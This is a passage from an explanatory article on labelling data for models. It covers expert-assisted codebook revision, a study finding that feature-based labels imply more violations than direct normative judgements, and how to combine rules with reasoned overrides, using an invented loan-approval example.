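
The team measured how often the six models' combined labels matched the experts' labels on 4,032 other remarks. The table shows the best result for each method.

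| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First version | – | 53.4% |
| After experts edited a model's changes | 0.9 hours | 53.7% |
| After experts answered questions | 3.0 hours | 60.5% |
| After experts labelled and explained cases | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| After six months of revision by the experts | About 300 hours, including labelling | 57.8% |

The three hours don't really replace the 300, because the experts did the short tasks after the six-month project and already knew the data and the difficult distinctions. The comparison may also be unfair to their final codebook. The experts never changed a label once they had agreed on it, even if they later changed the rule, so some test labels may follow older rules. The best codebook still led to wrong labels for more than a third of the remarks, and the study covered one project with two experts. Even so, the results support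 asking experts for a decision and a reason on disputed items and having a model draft the rule.

### Judging facts and judging violations

The strongest evidence against replacing judgement with simple rules comes from Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a policy on dogs in flats and a set of guidelines for online comments. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each policy, 20 people judged every one of 2,000 pictures or comments in each of two ways:

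- One group answered whether each feature was present, without seeing the policy. The researchers counted a violation if a person had found any of the three features.
- The other group read the policy and answered whether the item broke it, then marked the features that justified their answer.

The factual answers implied more violations under all four policies, although both methods should logically give the same result. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Zewe, in the MIT News article *Study*, gives the range as 8 to 20%, using a measure that ignores the direction of the difference for each item.

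Models trained on the factual labels also wrongly reported more violations than models trained on direct judgements. Their accuracy fell by as much as it would have if 20–40% of the training labels had been noisy.

One could object that the policies were badly written. "High sugar content" and "large dog" are vague, and unclear guidelines often cause disagreement. If the policy had banned dogs over 20 kg and annotators could see each dog's weight, the two groups would probably have agreed. The results partly support this objection, because differences were generally more common on items where people disagreed about the features.

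But vagueness alone doesn't explain why the answers differed in one direction. Both groups had to interpret the same vague words, yet people who knew they were judging a violation were less likely to find one. Balagopalan and colleagues also told a third group the purpose of the factual questions, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. This group's answers still differed from the direct judgements. The extra context didn't define "short" or "large", however, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a precise policy.

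The way the researchers combined the answers may have contributed. If someone wrongly reports each of three absent features 5% of the time, they will imply a violation 14% of the time, because any one mistake is enough. A person who gives a single verdict has only one chance to make a mistake. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since people who knew the policy also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. However, the people who knew the policy were marking features to justify a verdict, so those who had found no violation had little reason to mark any.

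Balagopalan and colleagues think a model should reproduce the direct judgements. That makes sense for a dress code, where a wrong accusation hurts someone. The case is less clear for the cold-remedy response, because giving a chatbot the benefit of the doubt could mean missing an overdose warning. The company might get safer labels by asking annotators whether the response tells the user to check the ingredients. It could have them label a few hundred responses both ways and have pharmacists examine those where the answers differ. All the participants came from Mechanical Turk, and the team had not yet tested whether experts such as doctors or lawyers show the same gap.

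### Combining rules with case judgements

Rules work best for criteria that are stable and easy to state, such as a minimum age. A limit on debt payments of 30% of income is just as easy to check, but whoever sets it is judging every future applicant in advance. A loan officer may reasonably want to approve someone at 32% whose last car payment is due next month.

The bank can use the rule by default and let officers override it if they give a reason. It should then keep a record of the rule as well as the individual labels. This one is invented:

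| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule and version | Applicants aged 21 to 24, version 1 |
| Author | Loan officer L-12, with verified training in credit risk |
| Records | 400 covered, 150 labels changed |
| Conflicts | 30 applicants also met the rule about recent moves, and both authors agreed to approve them |
| Overrides | 9, including 7 applicants who had changed employer but stayed in the same profession |
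| Model after retraining | Approves 94% of covered test applicants |

Seven overrides for the same reason suggest that the condition about time in the current job is too strict. The bank could change it to time in the same profession, check which other records the new version would affect, and retrain the model. A single unusual case should stay an override, because a rule with a condition for every exception would soon be hard to read and check for conflicts.

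Overrides reveal only the mistakes that an officer notices, so the bank also needs officers to review a random sample of the applications the rule covers, without seeing the rule's label. If officers often disagree with the rule, the bank should look at their reasons before deciding whether to change the rule or retrain the officers.
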